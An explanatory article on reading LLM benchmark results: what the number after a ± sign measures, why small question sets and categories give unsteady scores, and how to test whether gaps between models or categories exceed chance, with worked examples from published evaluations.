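# How much LLM scores vary across question categories and small question sets, and what standard deviations say about which model is better

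## What does a score on a few dozen questions tell you?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to what a user types. People who build, buy or study these models usually test how good each one is at a given kind of work with a benchmark, also called an evaluation, which is a fixed list of questions with known answers. Every model answers the same list. The results go into a table with a row for each model and a column for each kind of question. Each cell holds an average score, often followed by a ± sign and a second number.

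Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, but many have only a few dozen, divided among several categories, so one cell of a results table may rest on eight answers. Averages of so few answers are unsteady for several reasons. The test's writer could have picked other questions that would have served as well. A model may find arithmetic harder than recalling facts. Some metrics jump when a single answer changes, and a model that answers the same question twice may get it right only once. To tell which of two models is better, a reader has to judge whether the gap between their scores is larger than these causes could produce on their own.

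### From an answer to a score

The most common marking rule is all or nothing. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Under the instructions in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. Its accuracy is the mean of these points, so a model that answers 36 of 48 questions correctly has an accuracy of 36/48, or 75%.

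Some evaluations give partial credit. In *OrbitAI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) gave half a point for certain partly correct answers to questions about a company's documents and task lists. The mean works the same way with half points.

Answers are harder to grade when they are formulas. A program can easily compare two numbers, but a formula can be written in many equivalent ways. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, avoided this difficulty by supplying values for the symbols, so that each answer came out as a number. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a large mathematics benchmark, used a second language model to decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer.

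A model can lose marks because of errors in the marking or in the question itself. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists recheck answers to six physics benchmarks. In one problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the reference solution had √6P/18. These are equal, but the scoring program awarded 0. On the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists looked at questions that a leading model had apparently failed every time. They traced 148 of the 152 cases to the marking or a faulty question, and only four to the model. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

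On a test of 48 questions, one wrongly marked answer changes a model's accuracy by about two percentage points. A margin of error doesn't account for such mistakes, because its calculation assumes that every answer was marked correctly.

Even if the marking is sound, the 75% could be read as a measure of two different things, which evaluators often confuse. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger body of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, 75% is close to a full answer, and the only remaining doubt is whether the model would give the same replies again. But hardly anyone cares about these 48 questions except as a sample of the work the model will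 meet later, and a different sample would have given a different score.

### Why the question sets are small

More questions would make the sample better, but they are expensive to write, which is the main reason people don't add more. Good models already answer the easy questions, so a test that tells them apart needs questions that are hard, that have a definite answer, and that a person can write with reasonable effort. For *Soohak*, Son and colleagues paid contributors between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question, and a single problem in the hardest part of the collection often took an expert a day or more. Checking also takes time. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality control, or about two hours for each of the 449 questions kept.

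*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists more examples of small benchmarks. CUAD, a test of legal contract understanding, has 510 documents that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions.

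The number of questions can fall much further when people must also mark the answers. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. In *AquiLLM*, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked five astronomers to rate a system that uses a research group's own papers to answer questions. They chose ten questions in five categories, partly to keep the workload manageable, and three categories had only one question each. The highest average in the study, 4.73 out of 5, was for one of these single-question categories, and Boscoe and colleagues rightly caution against treating it as a result for the whole category.

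Their case is extreme, but the same thing happens when people divide large benchmarks into categories. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, with around 300 problems when they wrote, had 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. It has since grown only to 338 problems. *Soohak* has 1,141 questions, including its easier companion set. Of these, 269 are in number theory, but ten of its 38 subject areas have three questions or fewer, and mathematical logic has one. *TheoPhysEval* divides its 50 physics problems into 11 themes, which range from quantum field theory, with seven problems, to particle physics, with two.

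A large total number of questions therefore doesn't make a benchmark's score in each category reliable. Bowyer and colleagues argue that questions from different sub-tasks are not interchangeable draws from one pool. Papers seldom help readers judge how reliable a score is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

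### Two models and 48 questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 48 questions, eight in each of six categories, and every answer is either right or wrong.

| Category | A: correct out of 8 | B: correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | 8 | 6 |
| Definitions | 7 | 7 |
| Comparison | 7 | 4 |
| Causes | 6 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 6 |
| Table reading | 3 | 1 |
| **All 48 questions** | **36 (75.0%)** | **30 (62.5%)** |

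Real evaluations use question sets of this size. Before the June 2026 revision, Epoch AI tested models on 48 problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a score of 15 out of 48. Categories of eight questions are ordinary too. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* used 50 questions from radiation oncologists, including 11 on prostate cancer and seven on gynecological cancers.

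A leads by six questions, or 12.5 percentage points. It is ahead in three categories, level in two and behind in arithmetic. Both models get the same 27 questions right and the same nine wrong, so those 36 questions don't separate them. Of the other 12, only A gets nine right and only B gets three right.

Four ideas from statistics do most of the work in deciding what to make of these counts.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of individual values from their mean. It means little until one knows which values. Here they are A's 48 question scores, whose mean is 0.75. Thirty-six of the scores are 1, a distance of 0.25 from the mean, and twelve are 0, a distance of 0.75. To get the SD, square each distance, average the squares and take the square root:

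√[(36 × 0.25² + 12 × 0.75²) / 48] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.43

When every score is 0 or 1, the SD is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the accuracy. This again gives 0.43 for A. Since a reader can calculate this kind of SD from the accuracy alone, reporting it adds no information. An SD of the six category scores, or of the scores from several runs of the test, would measure something different.

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance of an estimated mean from the true mean. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains it with a thought experiment. If researchers measured the blood sugar of 36 people from a city, then another 36, and so on, the mean would differ from group to group, and the SE is the SD of those means. Dividing the SD of one sample by the square root of its size gives a good estimate of the SE, so nobody needs to repeat the study. Habibzadeh's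 36 readings had an SD of 30, so the estimated SE was 30/√36 = 5, close to the 5.01 found from ten thousand imaginary repetitions.

For a test, the questions take the place of the people. A's SE is 0.433/√48 = 0.0625, or 6.25 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the SE takes four times as many questions.

A confidence interval turns the SE into a range. The textbook 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for A is 75 ± 12.25, or roughly 63% to 87%. The same calculation for B gives roughly 49% to 76%. The 95% describes the method rather than any single range. If someone drew many sets of 48 questions and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain A's true accuracy over the whole body of similar questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the real share tends to be lower with small sets, so these ranges are if anything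 too narrow.

These ranges are wide and overlap, but the overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. The two calculations treat A and B as if they had answered different questions, when they answered the same ones. A paired comparison uses this by analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each question. A minus B is +1 on nine questions, −1 on three and 0 on the other 36, so the mean difference is (9 − 3)/48 = 0.125.

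This is necessarily the same 12.5 points as before, but comparing the models question by question gives a better way to judge the gap. A very hard question lowers both models' scores, so its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Arawjo recommends comparing models this way because comparisons within each question cancel the noise that the models share. In the example, that leaves 12 questions on which A and B differ, and A leads because it wins nine of them.

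*TheoPhysEval* is a real case with even less evidence to separate two models. With web search allowed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, all of which Astra also solved. The comparison between two of the strongest models available therefore depends on three problems. According to Chandra and colleagues, Opus failed one of the three because it repeatedly hit its output length limit.

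Many tests ask a model to pick items out of a larger set, such as the clauses in a contract that a lawyer should see. These tests are usually scored with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a type of average that stays close to the lower one. Unlike accuracy, F1 is not a plain average of separate question scores, so the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply to it.

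Even with plain accuracy, it is hard to tell whether A is better than B. Each model answered 48 questions, and A got six more right than B. Another 48 questions of the same kinds would have produced a different gap, perhaps a wider one or one in B's favour.

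## What does the number after the ± sign measure?

Evaluators use the number after the ± sign to report at least four different measures of spread. Two reports on the same 48 answers could therefore give model A's score as "75 ± 22" and "75 ± 6", and both could be right.

| Number after the ± | Value for A, in percentage points | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| SD across questions | 44 | Typical distance of one question's score from 75% |
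| SD across categories | 22 | Typical distance of one category's score from 75% |
| SE of the mean | 6 | Typical distance of a 48-question score from A's accuracy on all similar questions |
| SD across runs | Unknown | Typical distance of one run's score from the average of many runs |

Some authors print half the width of a 95% confidence interval instead, which for A would be 12.

What the number measures varies by field. In medicine, according to Habibzadeh, clinical articles mostly give an SD beside the mean, while basic science papers give an SE. AI companies that draw error bars mostly make them one SE long on each side, as Arawjo reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), and often don't label them clearly. The data company Scale AI, for example, calls the number on its leaderboard only a "range".

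### Computing the numbers for model A

The earlier SD across questions, 0.43, came from dividing the sum of the squared distances, 9, by 48 and taking the square root. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less than the number of values, because values lie slightly closer to their own sample's mean than to the true mean. This gives √(9/47) ≈ 0.44, or 44 points.

The SD across categories is based on six percentages: 100, 87.5, 87.5, 75, 62.5 and 37.5. Their squared distances from the mean of 75 add up to 2,500, so the SD is √(2,500/5), or about 22. Part of this spread may come from real differences between the categories, and part from chance, since each category has only eight questions.

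The SE is the 6 points already calculated.

The example has too little data to compute the SD across runs, because A answered each question only once. A model that always gives the same replies could get 36 right, and its SD across runs would be zero. So could a model with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, but its SD would be √(0.75 × 0.25/48), or about 6 percentage points. A's SD is probably between these two values, and estimating it requires more runs.

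### Why the SD across questions adds nothing

The formula √[p(1 − p)] for the SD of right-or-wrong scores takes only a few steps to derive. If a model gets a share p of the questions right, those scores are 1, at a distance of 1 − p from the mean. The other scores are 0, at a distance of p. The average squared distance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

and the SD is the square root of that. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n changes it only slightly.

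The formula depends only on accuracy, so the SD is always 50 points at 50% accuracy, 30 at 90% and 10 at 99%. It falls only because more of the scores are 1, so a lower SD doesn't mean that a better model is steadier.

The SD does carry information when questions allow partial credit. For example, a model that earned exactly three quarters of a point on every question would have a mean of 75% and an SD of zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used the formula for 0/1 scores even where scores could be fractions, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

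A mean ± SD, which people often read as the range containing most values, can include impossible scores. For A the range is 31% to 119%, although every question scores either 0 or 100%. This happens at almost any accuracy p. The upper end, p + √[p(1 − p)], is above 1 whenever p is between one half and 1, and the lower end is below 0 whenever p is between 0 and one half. The author checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns against symmetric error bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates, and tells authors to make clear whether a bar is an SD or an SE.

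### Six category scores in one number

The SD across categories adds information because the overall accuracy doesn't determine it, but it is a poor summary of scores that bunch near the top with one far below. A's mean ± SD across categories runs from 53% to 97%. This range extends equally far above and below the mean, although no category can be more than 25 points above A's mean and table reading is 37.5 points below it. Two SDs on each side, a range that would hold about 95% of the values in a bell-shaped distribution, would stretch from 30% to 120%.

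Different sets of scores can also have the same mean and SD. A model with 8, 8, 6, 6, 4 and 4 right in the six categories would have the same mean as A, 75%, and the same SD, 22 points. But its lowest category score would be 50%, while A's is 37.5%. Someone who needs a score of at least 50% in every category could use this model but not A.

B's SD across categories is 27 points. Table reading, where B got one of eight questions right, accounts for two thirds of the variance. Without that category, the SD would be 14. When there are only six categories, it is better to print all six scores.

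### What overlapping bars show

Checking whether error bars overlap, a common way to compare two models, doesn't work with SD bars. With the SD across questions as the error bar, A's runs from 31% to 119% and B's from 14% to 111%, so they overlap almost entirely. If the test had 48,000 questions and both accuracies stayed the same, the SDs would hardly change, and the bars would overlap as much as before. But each SE would be about 0.2 points, so the 12.5-point gap would leave no doubt that A was better.

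The same example shows why a mean can be precise even when the SD is large. The SD across questions is large because a model gets some questions right and others wrong, and adding more questions doesn't change that. But adding more questions does shrink the SE, which measures the precision of the mean.

Bars that show the SD across categories are no better for comparing models. A rival that got exactly one question fewer than A in every category would score 62.5%, with the same SD of 22 points. A's bar would run from 53% to 97% and the rival's from 40% to 85%, so they would overlap heavily even though A won all six categories. Both bars are long because both models score higher in some categories than in others, which doesn't show which model is better.

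SE bars are relevant to comparing two models, but whether they overlap is a bad test. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the SE of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 1.4 times a single SE when the two SEs are equal. When SE bars just touch, the means are two SEs apart, or 1.4 times the SE of the gap. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. When 95% confidence intervals just touch, the probability is about 0.6%, so the intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant.

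SE bars are even weaker evidence when there are very few values. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, a mean ± SE is a 68% confidence interval for a large sample but only a 58% interval for three values.

Experienced researchers also misread error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medical journals to move two means with error bars on a website until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and didn't adequately distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals. Many also didn't recognize that it matters whether the two means come from separate groups or from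 repeated measurements of the same group.

That last mistake matters especially for benchmarks, where every model usually answers the same questions. The SE bars of A and B overlap by less than a point, but the rule for separate question sets doesn't apply to them.

People also make the opposite mistake of reading a short SE bar as a sign that individual results hardly vary. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments on this confusion, which was found even among experts. On the imaginary test with 48,000 questions, A's score would be 75 ± 0.2, but A would still get one question in four wrong.

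### Reading a real table

Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) reported both an SD and an SE for every score in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*. They gave 15 models 102 multiple-choice physics questions from four standard tests, and each model answered each question ten times. Almost all the questions required the model to interpret an image. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76.2%, with an SD of 2.6 and an SE of 0.8.

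An SD of 2.6 is far too small to be the SD across questions, which would be about 43 points at this accuracy if each question were answered once and marked right or wrong. It is also too small to be the SD across the four tests, which is 20 points, since o3 scored 87.4%, 88.5%, 74.0% and 45.5% on them.

Polverini and Gregorcic calculated a variance for each question from its ten answers, added up these variances and took the square root. A question that o3 got right all ten times added nothing to the sum, and one it got right five times added 0.25. Their SD therefore measures variation across runs. If o3 took the whole test again, its score would typically be about 2.6 points from its average. Dividing the SD by √10 gives the SE of 0.8, which measures how precisely ten runs establish that average. Polverini and Gregorcic point out that more runs would shrink the SE but not the SD.

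Neither number allows for the choice of questions. The table contains enough information to estimate that part as well:

1. An SD of 2.6% of 102 questions is about 2.65 questions. Squaring this and dividing by 102 gives an average variance between runs of 0.069 per question.
2. The total variance of all the right-or-wrong answers is 0.762 × 0.238 ≈ 0.181.
3. The remaining 0.112 is the variance between questions, because o3 nearly always gets some right and nearly always gets others wrong.
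4. The SE for a sample of 102 such questions is √(0.112/102) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

This is about four times the printed SE. A more extreme case is Google's small model Gemma 3-4b, which scored 25.0% on the 20 questions about geometrical optics, with an SD and an SE of 0.0. It got the same five questions right in all ten runs. The zeros correctly measure run-to-run variation, but 20 questions aren't enough to determine the model's accuracy in optics exactly. The SE for the choice of questions is about 10 points.

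### These questions or all questions like them

The right number for o3 is 0.8 for accuracy on these 102 questions alone, and 3.3 for accuracy on all questions like them. NIST distinguished the two in February 2026, calling the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

Miller's formula for the variance of a mean score shows which ± belongs to each:

variance of the mean = (variance between questions + average variance between runs) / number of questions

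For generalized accuracy, both terms in the brackets count, because another test would contain different questions, perhaps harder ones. Only the variance between runs counts for benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) explains that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise.

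The ordinary SE, which is 6 points for A, includes both terms, so it fits generalized accuracy but is usually too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST researchers demonstrated this by testing 22 leading models on three benchmarks. A chart in NIST's *New Report* shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The ordinary method's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

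NIST also found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The physics study seems to contain such a pair. On its 102 questions, o3 beat o4 mini by 4.7 points. Both have a printed SE of 0.8, so the SE of the gap across reruns is about 1.1 points. The gap is four times that, so o3 is almost certainly better on these particular questions. The SEs rise to 3.3 and 3.8 points when they include the choice of questions. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the SE of the gap would be about 5 points, which is more than the gap. Because they answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would probably give a smaller SE, but the table doesn't contain the scores needed for that.

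Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the spread comes from each source. The models in the NIST study averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question. If the two sets had equal numbers of questions and the models answered each question many times, the table problems would have a smaller ± for benchmark accuracy and a larger ± for generalized accuracy.

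Evaluators disagree about which accuracy to report. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions* recommends treating the benchmark as fixed when reporting results on a published test and when comparing two models on the same problems. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, also treats its questions as fixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) checked its confidence intervals by simulating 1,000 repeat evaluations on the same questions and counting how often the intervals contained the true mean. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that most people care about the ability behind a score rather than the specific questions, so the error bar must account for the choice of questions.

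The second view is more convincing for someone choosing a model to use, because their questions won't be the ones in the benchmark. But Miller's formulas for the SE of generalized accuracy assume that the questions are random draws from a huge imaginary population, which is seldom true because people write or select them. If they prefer tricky questions, a model may do much better in everyday use than you would expect from its score and SE.

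The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) doubts that error bars help with very small tests. In *standard error of what now*, he mocks how the NeurIPS rules on error bars have grown from a single line in 2021. With 15 questions, he argues, nobody needs statistics: "Just look at the answers!" He considers it interesting in itself if a machine can solve even one very hard problem.

Recht is right about that kind of result, and reading the answers can also reveal faulty marking that no error bar would show. But reading all of A's and B's answers would not tell a buyer whether A, which leads by six questions, would still lead on another 48. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a reply on a statistics blog, shares some of Recht's worry that statistics can make results look more rigorous than they are, but objects to error bars whose meaning readers can't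 determine. Miller suggests printing the number of questions and putting the SE in parentheses with the score. A's entry could be "75.0% (SE 6.3 points, 48 questions, one run)".

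## Are differences between question categories real or chance?

Model A got all eight fact-recall questions right but only three of the eight table-reading questions. On a test this short, even a model that was equally good in every category would probably score higher in some than in others. The difference between A's scores needs an explanation, such as a weakness in reading tables, only if it is larger than chance would produce.

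### How much six equal categories would scatter

Suppose A's true accuracy were 75% in every category. Each category score would be the mean of eight right-or-wrong answers, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.153

The six scores would therefore have an SD of about 15 percentage points even if no category were harder than the others. A's six scores have an SD of 22 points, so chance could explain much of the spread.

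Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of right answers out of eight, a category with a true accuracy of 75% would get a perfect score about 10% of the time and four or fewer right answers about 11% of the time. Across six categories with this accuracy, the best and worst would be three questions (37.5 points) apart on average, while A's best and worst are five questions apart.

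Table reading looks worse when considered alone, because a category with a true accuracy of 75% would yield three or fewer right answers only 2.7% of the time. That figure applies if someone predicted before the test that A would do badly on tables. If someone picked out the lowest score after seeing the results, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one of six categories would fall that low, which is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁶, or about 15%.

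### Subtracting the chance variance

SDs don't add up, but variances, which are their squares, do. On average, the variance of the observed category scores is the between-category variance (the variance of the true accuracies) plus the sampling variance that comes from having only eight questions in each category. An evaluator can measure the total, estimate the sampling part and subtract it:

1. The SD of A's category scores, 22 points, is 0.224 as a proportion. Squaring it gives an observed variance of 0.050.
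2. The sampling variance of a category score is about p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the score and n the number of questions. For A's categories this gives 0, 0.016, 0.016, 0.027, 0.033 and 0.033, with a mean of 0.021.
3. Subtracting leaves 0.029. The square root is 0.17, so the estimated SD of A's true accuracies is 17 points.

Dividing by n − 1 in step 2 makes the same correction as in the SD of a sample, but the result for a single category can still be implausible. For fact recall it is zero, which would mean that another perfect score was certain on eight new questions. Averaging over the categories reduces the effect of such errors.

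By this estimate, a little over half of the observed variance reflects real differences, but six scores are too few to estimate this figure precisely. If all the categories were equally hard and A still got 36 questions right, the same calculation would give a positive variance about half the time. Evaluators set negative results to zero. For B, the calculation is 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.050, or an SD of 22 points.

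Partial pooling uses the between-category variance to adjust each category's score. The subtraction doesn't apply directly to F1, because F1 also depends on how many true items each category contains.

### Testing whether the categories differ at all

The chi-square test, the standard test of homogeneity, gives the probability that equally hard categories would produce scores at least as uneven as the observed ones. If A's 36 right and 12 wrong answers were spread evenly, each category would have six right and two wrong. For each of the twelve counts, the squared difference between the observed and expected number is divided by the expected number, and the results are added up. The squared differences sum to 16 for the right answers and 16 for the wrong ones, so the total is 16/6 + 16/2 ≈ 10.7.

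The total has five degrees of freedom because the overall score and any five category scores determine the sixth. A chi-square table gives a p-value of about 0.06, which means that equally hard categories would produce scores at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

That p-value comes from a smooth curve that approximates the true distribution only when the counts are fairly large. A common rule of thumb is that every cell should have an expected count of at least five. A's expected number of wrong answers is two in every category, so half the cells fall below five, and these cells contribute three quarters of the total.

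A permutation test avoids the approximation by shuffling A's 48 results, 36 right and 12 wrong, and dealing them into six groups of eight. The shuffle ignores category, so any unevenness between the groups is due to chance. Repeating it thousands of times on a computer estimates how often chance produces groups at least as uneven as A's real categories. With only 48 results, a computer can also count all of the roughly 70 billion possible arrangements, which gives an exact p-value of 0.068.

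The chi-square test was therefore close in this case, but an evaluator could not have known that without checking. Neither result establishes that A's categories differ, but with so few questions the test could easily miss a real difference. By a rough calculation, if A's true accuracies had an SD of 17 points, a test with eight questions per category would reach the usual 5% cutoff less than half the time.

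The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.026 for B, which is below the cutoff, while A's is above it. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and A and B have similar patterns of scores, with table reading far below the rest. The p-values therefore don't show that B is uneven and A is not.

Both models did worst on table reading, but this doesn't confirm that it is the hardest category, because they answered the same eight questions. If the test's writer happened to choose eight unusually difficult tables, both models would score badly, and so would other models. Testing more models can show that these eight questions are hard, but finding out whether table reading is hard in general requires more questions. If all eight questions referred to one table, even the permutation test would overstate the evidence for a difference between categories, because it treats the questions as independent.

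How the questions were chosen matters for the same reason. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions. When an author picks questions by hand, a gap between two categories may partly reflect the author choosing harder questions for one of them, and none of these calculations can detect that.

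### The smallest categories come first and last

A's categories all have eight questions, so chance affects their scores about equally. In most benchmarks the category sizes differ, and chance moves the scores of small categories much more than those of large ones. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) gives that name to the formula for the standard error, SD/√n, because of the harm people have done by ignoring it.

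One of Wainer's examples is kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, and so do the counties with the highest rates. Counties in both groups have few inhabitants. A county of 100 people with no kidney cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates, and a single death would give it one of the highest.

Wainer and Harris Zwerling found the same pattern in the fifth-grade scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 smallest schools were among the top 50 and nine were among the bottom 50. If size made no difference, one or two would be expected in each group. Wainer says people who overlooked this pattern spent more than a billion dollars on making schools smaller. Real differences can exist alongside the chance pattern. Among eleventh-graders, small schools were again overrepresented at both ends, but students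 at larger schools did better on average.

Small categories also tend to come first or last by chance when a benchmark's categories are ranked by score. If a model's true accuracy is 75% in every category, it will get a perfect score in a four-question category 32% of the time, but in a 40-question category only about once in 100,000 tests. *Soohak* has a single question in mathematical logic, so a model that answers it once scores either 0% or 100%. Logic will therefore rank first or last among every model's subjects, perhaps tied with others, however much the model knows about logic.

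### Gaps too large for chance

A study of hospital records found one well-supported gap between question categories and another that depends on very few questions. American hospitals report heart procedures to a national registry, and trained staff called abstractors answer hundreds of set questions from each patient's file. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on 232 of these questions for up to 25 patients each. Before seeing any of the models' answers, two abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved, so the models' errors could not have influenced the categories.

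The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each.

| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy | SD across questions (points) | SE of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | 96.1% | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Presence of a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Laboratory and physiological values | 10 | 90.1% | 9.0 | 2.8 |
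| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Event timing | 4 | 62.0% | 30.4 | 15.2 |

Matheson and colleagues emphasize the 34.1-point gap between the top and bottom rows. But the bottom row, event timing, is the smallest category, with only four questions. The models were right 20% of the time about when the patient arrived, 60% about the discharge, 80% about the end of the procedure and 88% about its start. Without the arrival question, the category's mean would be 76%, almost the same as for clinical interpretation. The study's test found no significant difference between event timing and clinical interpretation.

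The evidence that clinical interpretation scores lower is much stronger. Its 22 questions average 19.5 points less than the medication and event flags, a gap nearly five times its standard error. The gap might have been wider if one model had answered every question, because the researchers gave the more complex questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simpler ones to the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. The order of the three highest-scoring categories could easily be chance, though the researchers describe a steady fall in accuracy from one category to the next. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study.

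The spread across individual questions is also mostly real. The 157 accuracies have an SD of 13.4 points, and each is based on 20 to 25 answers. Subtracting the sampling variance, as for model A, leaves an SD of about 12 points. With many questions and more answers to each, chance accounts for only about a seventh of the variance.

Even a 50-question test can reveal a real difference if the difference is large enough. Genc, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment*, gave four models 50 multiple-choice questions about treating cardiac arrest and similar emergencies. Of these, 29 tested factual knowledge, 12 included images and nine were about patient cases. The researchers asked each question three times and, under their strictest rule, counted it as correct only if all three answers were right.

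| Category | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (29) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Images (12) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Cases (9) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| **All 50 questions** | **50** | **46** | **43** | **35** |

All four models got every knowledge question right, so Gemini's seven failures and Claude's four were all among the other 21 questions. If each model's failures were spread at random over all the questions, this would happen in about one in 860 shuffles for Gemini and one in 38 for Claude.

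The nine case questions can't support a ranking of the models because the order changes with the scoring rule. Claude beats DeepSeek seven to six under the strictest rule, but loses seven to eight if two right answers out of three are enough. If one is enough, Gemini gets credit for all nine questions.

These models are also old, and newer ones can score so high that their results hardly vary between categories. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 specialty-training exam questions correctly. Several other models also disagreed with the answer key on the remaining question, which dates from 2011–2012, so the key may be out of date. A model with one mistake will have a perfect score in every category but one, and its score in that category will depend mainly on how many questions the category has.

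### What a real gap can mean

Ruling out chance doesn't show that a model lacks the skill a category is named after. DeepSeek R1's score of 0 out of 12 on the image questions is certainly not bad luck. A model that guessed at random among the five options would get at least one of its three tries right on about half the questions, but DeepSeek got every try wrong. Genc and colleagues explain that the version they tested couldn't take images as input. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it understands heart rhythms. On the 38 questions without images, DeepSeek and Gemini each got 35 right, although their overall scores of 70% and 86% make DeepSeek look much weaker.

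The test set-up produced an even larger gap in *OrbitAI*. Gupta and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite without access to the company documents, tasks and messages that the questions were about. In the main set of 80 questions, it scored 0% on the 32 that required several of these sources and 100% on the 16 whose answers were not in the sources. The correct response to those 16 was to say that they could not be answered, and a model without the sources has little basis for any other response.

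Sometimes scores differ between questions because of how the questions are worded. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The models' average agreement with a human expert ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others. With 38 studies, the standard error for one model on one question is at most 8 points, so chance can't explain that range.

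The worst question was whether a study included plots of the estimated trajectories for each statistical model it had tested. The language models often answered yes when they found one plot, while the expert required a plot for every statistical model. After van der Kuil and colleagues revised the checklist, the lowest agreement rose to between 40% and 60%. Part of that improvement came from removing questions, including the worst one, but clearer wording also helped, such as adding examples of the evidence that would justify a yes to one question.

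*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) covered 11 clinical specialties. On its 130 four-option questions about speech and language pathology, ten models scored between 27% and 35%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-70B scored 34% there and 93% on clinical psychology. The category has enough questions to rule out chance as the explanation for that gap. The models may know little about the field, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, so someone should check the key before drawing conclusions about the models.

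Subject labels can also mislead readers who assume a subject is equally hard on every test. NIST estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond from the answers of 22 models and found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for them. In *FrontierScience* (2026), which has one set of olympiad-style questions and one of research problems, models did best on chemistry in both sets. This difference comes mainly from which chemistry questions each test contains, and perhaps partly from which models took it.

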